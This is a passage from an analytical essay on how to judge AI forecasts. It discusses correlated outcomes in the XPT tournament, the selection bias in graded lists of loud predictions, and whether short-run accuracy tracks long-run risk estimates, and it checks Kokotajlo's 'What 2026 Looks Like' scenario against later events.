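The XPT's four AI results show how much it matters whether outcomes are linked. If the four were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all of them happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. Anyone who had given odds that low and then seen all four happen ought to thoroughly rethink their forecasts. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, or about 1 in 12, which an expert could fairly call bad luck.

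Adding more benchmarks won't solve this problem, because the same unexpected developments will affect next year's scores on all of them. Forecasts made in different years help more, because AI progress may be faster than expected in one year and slower in another.

### Who chooses the questions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd's. It tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

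Both verdicts can be right, each about its own sample of predictions. Predictions attract attention by being extreme, so a list of loud predictions will contain many that fail. Todd's list consists largely of benchmarks and revenue, which researchers track because they are changing. Few forecasters would choose a benchmark on which AI had made no progress for years.

The grading rule can matter as much as the choice of prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose. The increase refutes his advice, but his forecast was about deep learning's capability, not employment. The same confusion of capability with adoption affects the ESPAI's question on occupations (section 2).

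Panels such as LEAP avoid some of this by fixing questions and rules in advance. They would avoid more if they drew benchmarks at random from a long list and reported on every one, including those their developers abandoned.

### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

People mainly want to know whose forecasts of AGI or extinction to trust, but those forecasts can't be scored yet. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

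The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

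Accuracy could still be a useful guide. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a good total score is weak evidence of anyone's grasp of AI in particular. All the XPT's participants were also fairly skilled, which makes any link harder to see.

A better test will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds favouring the experts' outlook over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold, but otherwise they will barely change.

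### From benchmarks to politics

People who are good at forecasting AI capabilities may not be as good at forecasting how people will respond to them. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that earned him much of his reputation. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the story's claims and found that the technical ones had mostly held up. Chatbots did start writing notes to themselves and then turn into agents, and the largest training run of 2024 was about as big as he had predicted.

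The political and cultural claims were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and AI that shifted people's political views. He has said that he basically missed on propaganda and was probably wrong about AI shifting political views. *AI 2027* has China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Digest's respondents similarly overestimated public concern about technology threefold.

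Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend trends in capabilities, but there is no such trend for whether the United States and China will negotiate. The evidence for this is weak, since most of it comes from one person's stories, and people also badly missed a measurable trend when they forecast revenue. The explanation still matters for the November dates, because converting them into overall forecasts requires a political forecast of how likely a slowdown is (section 7).
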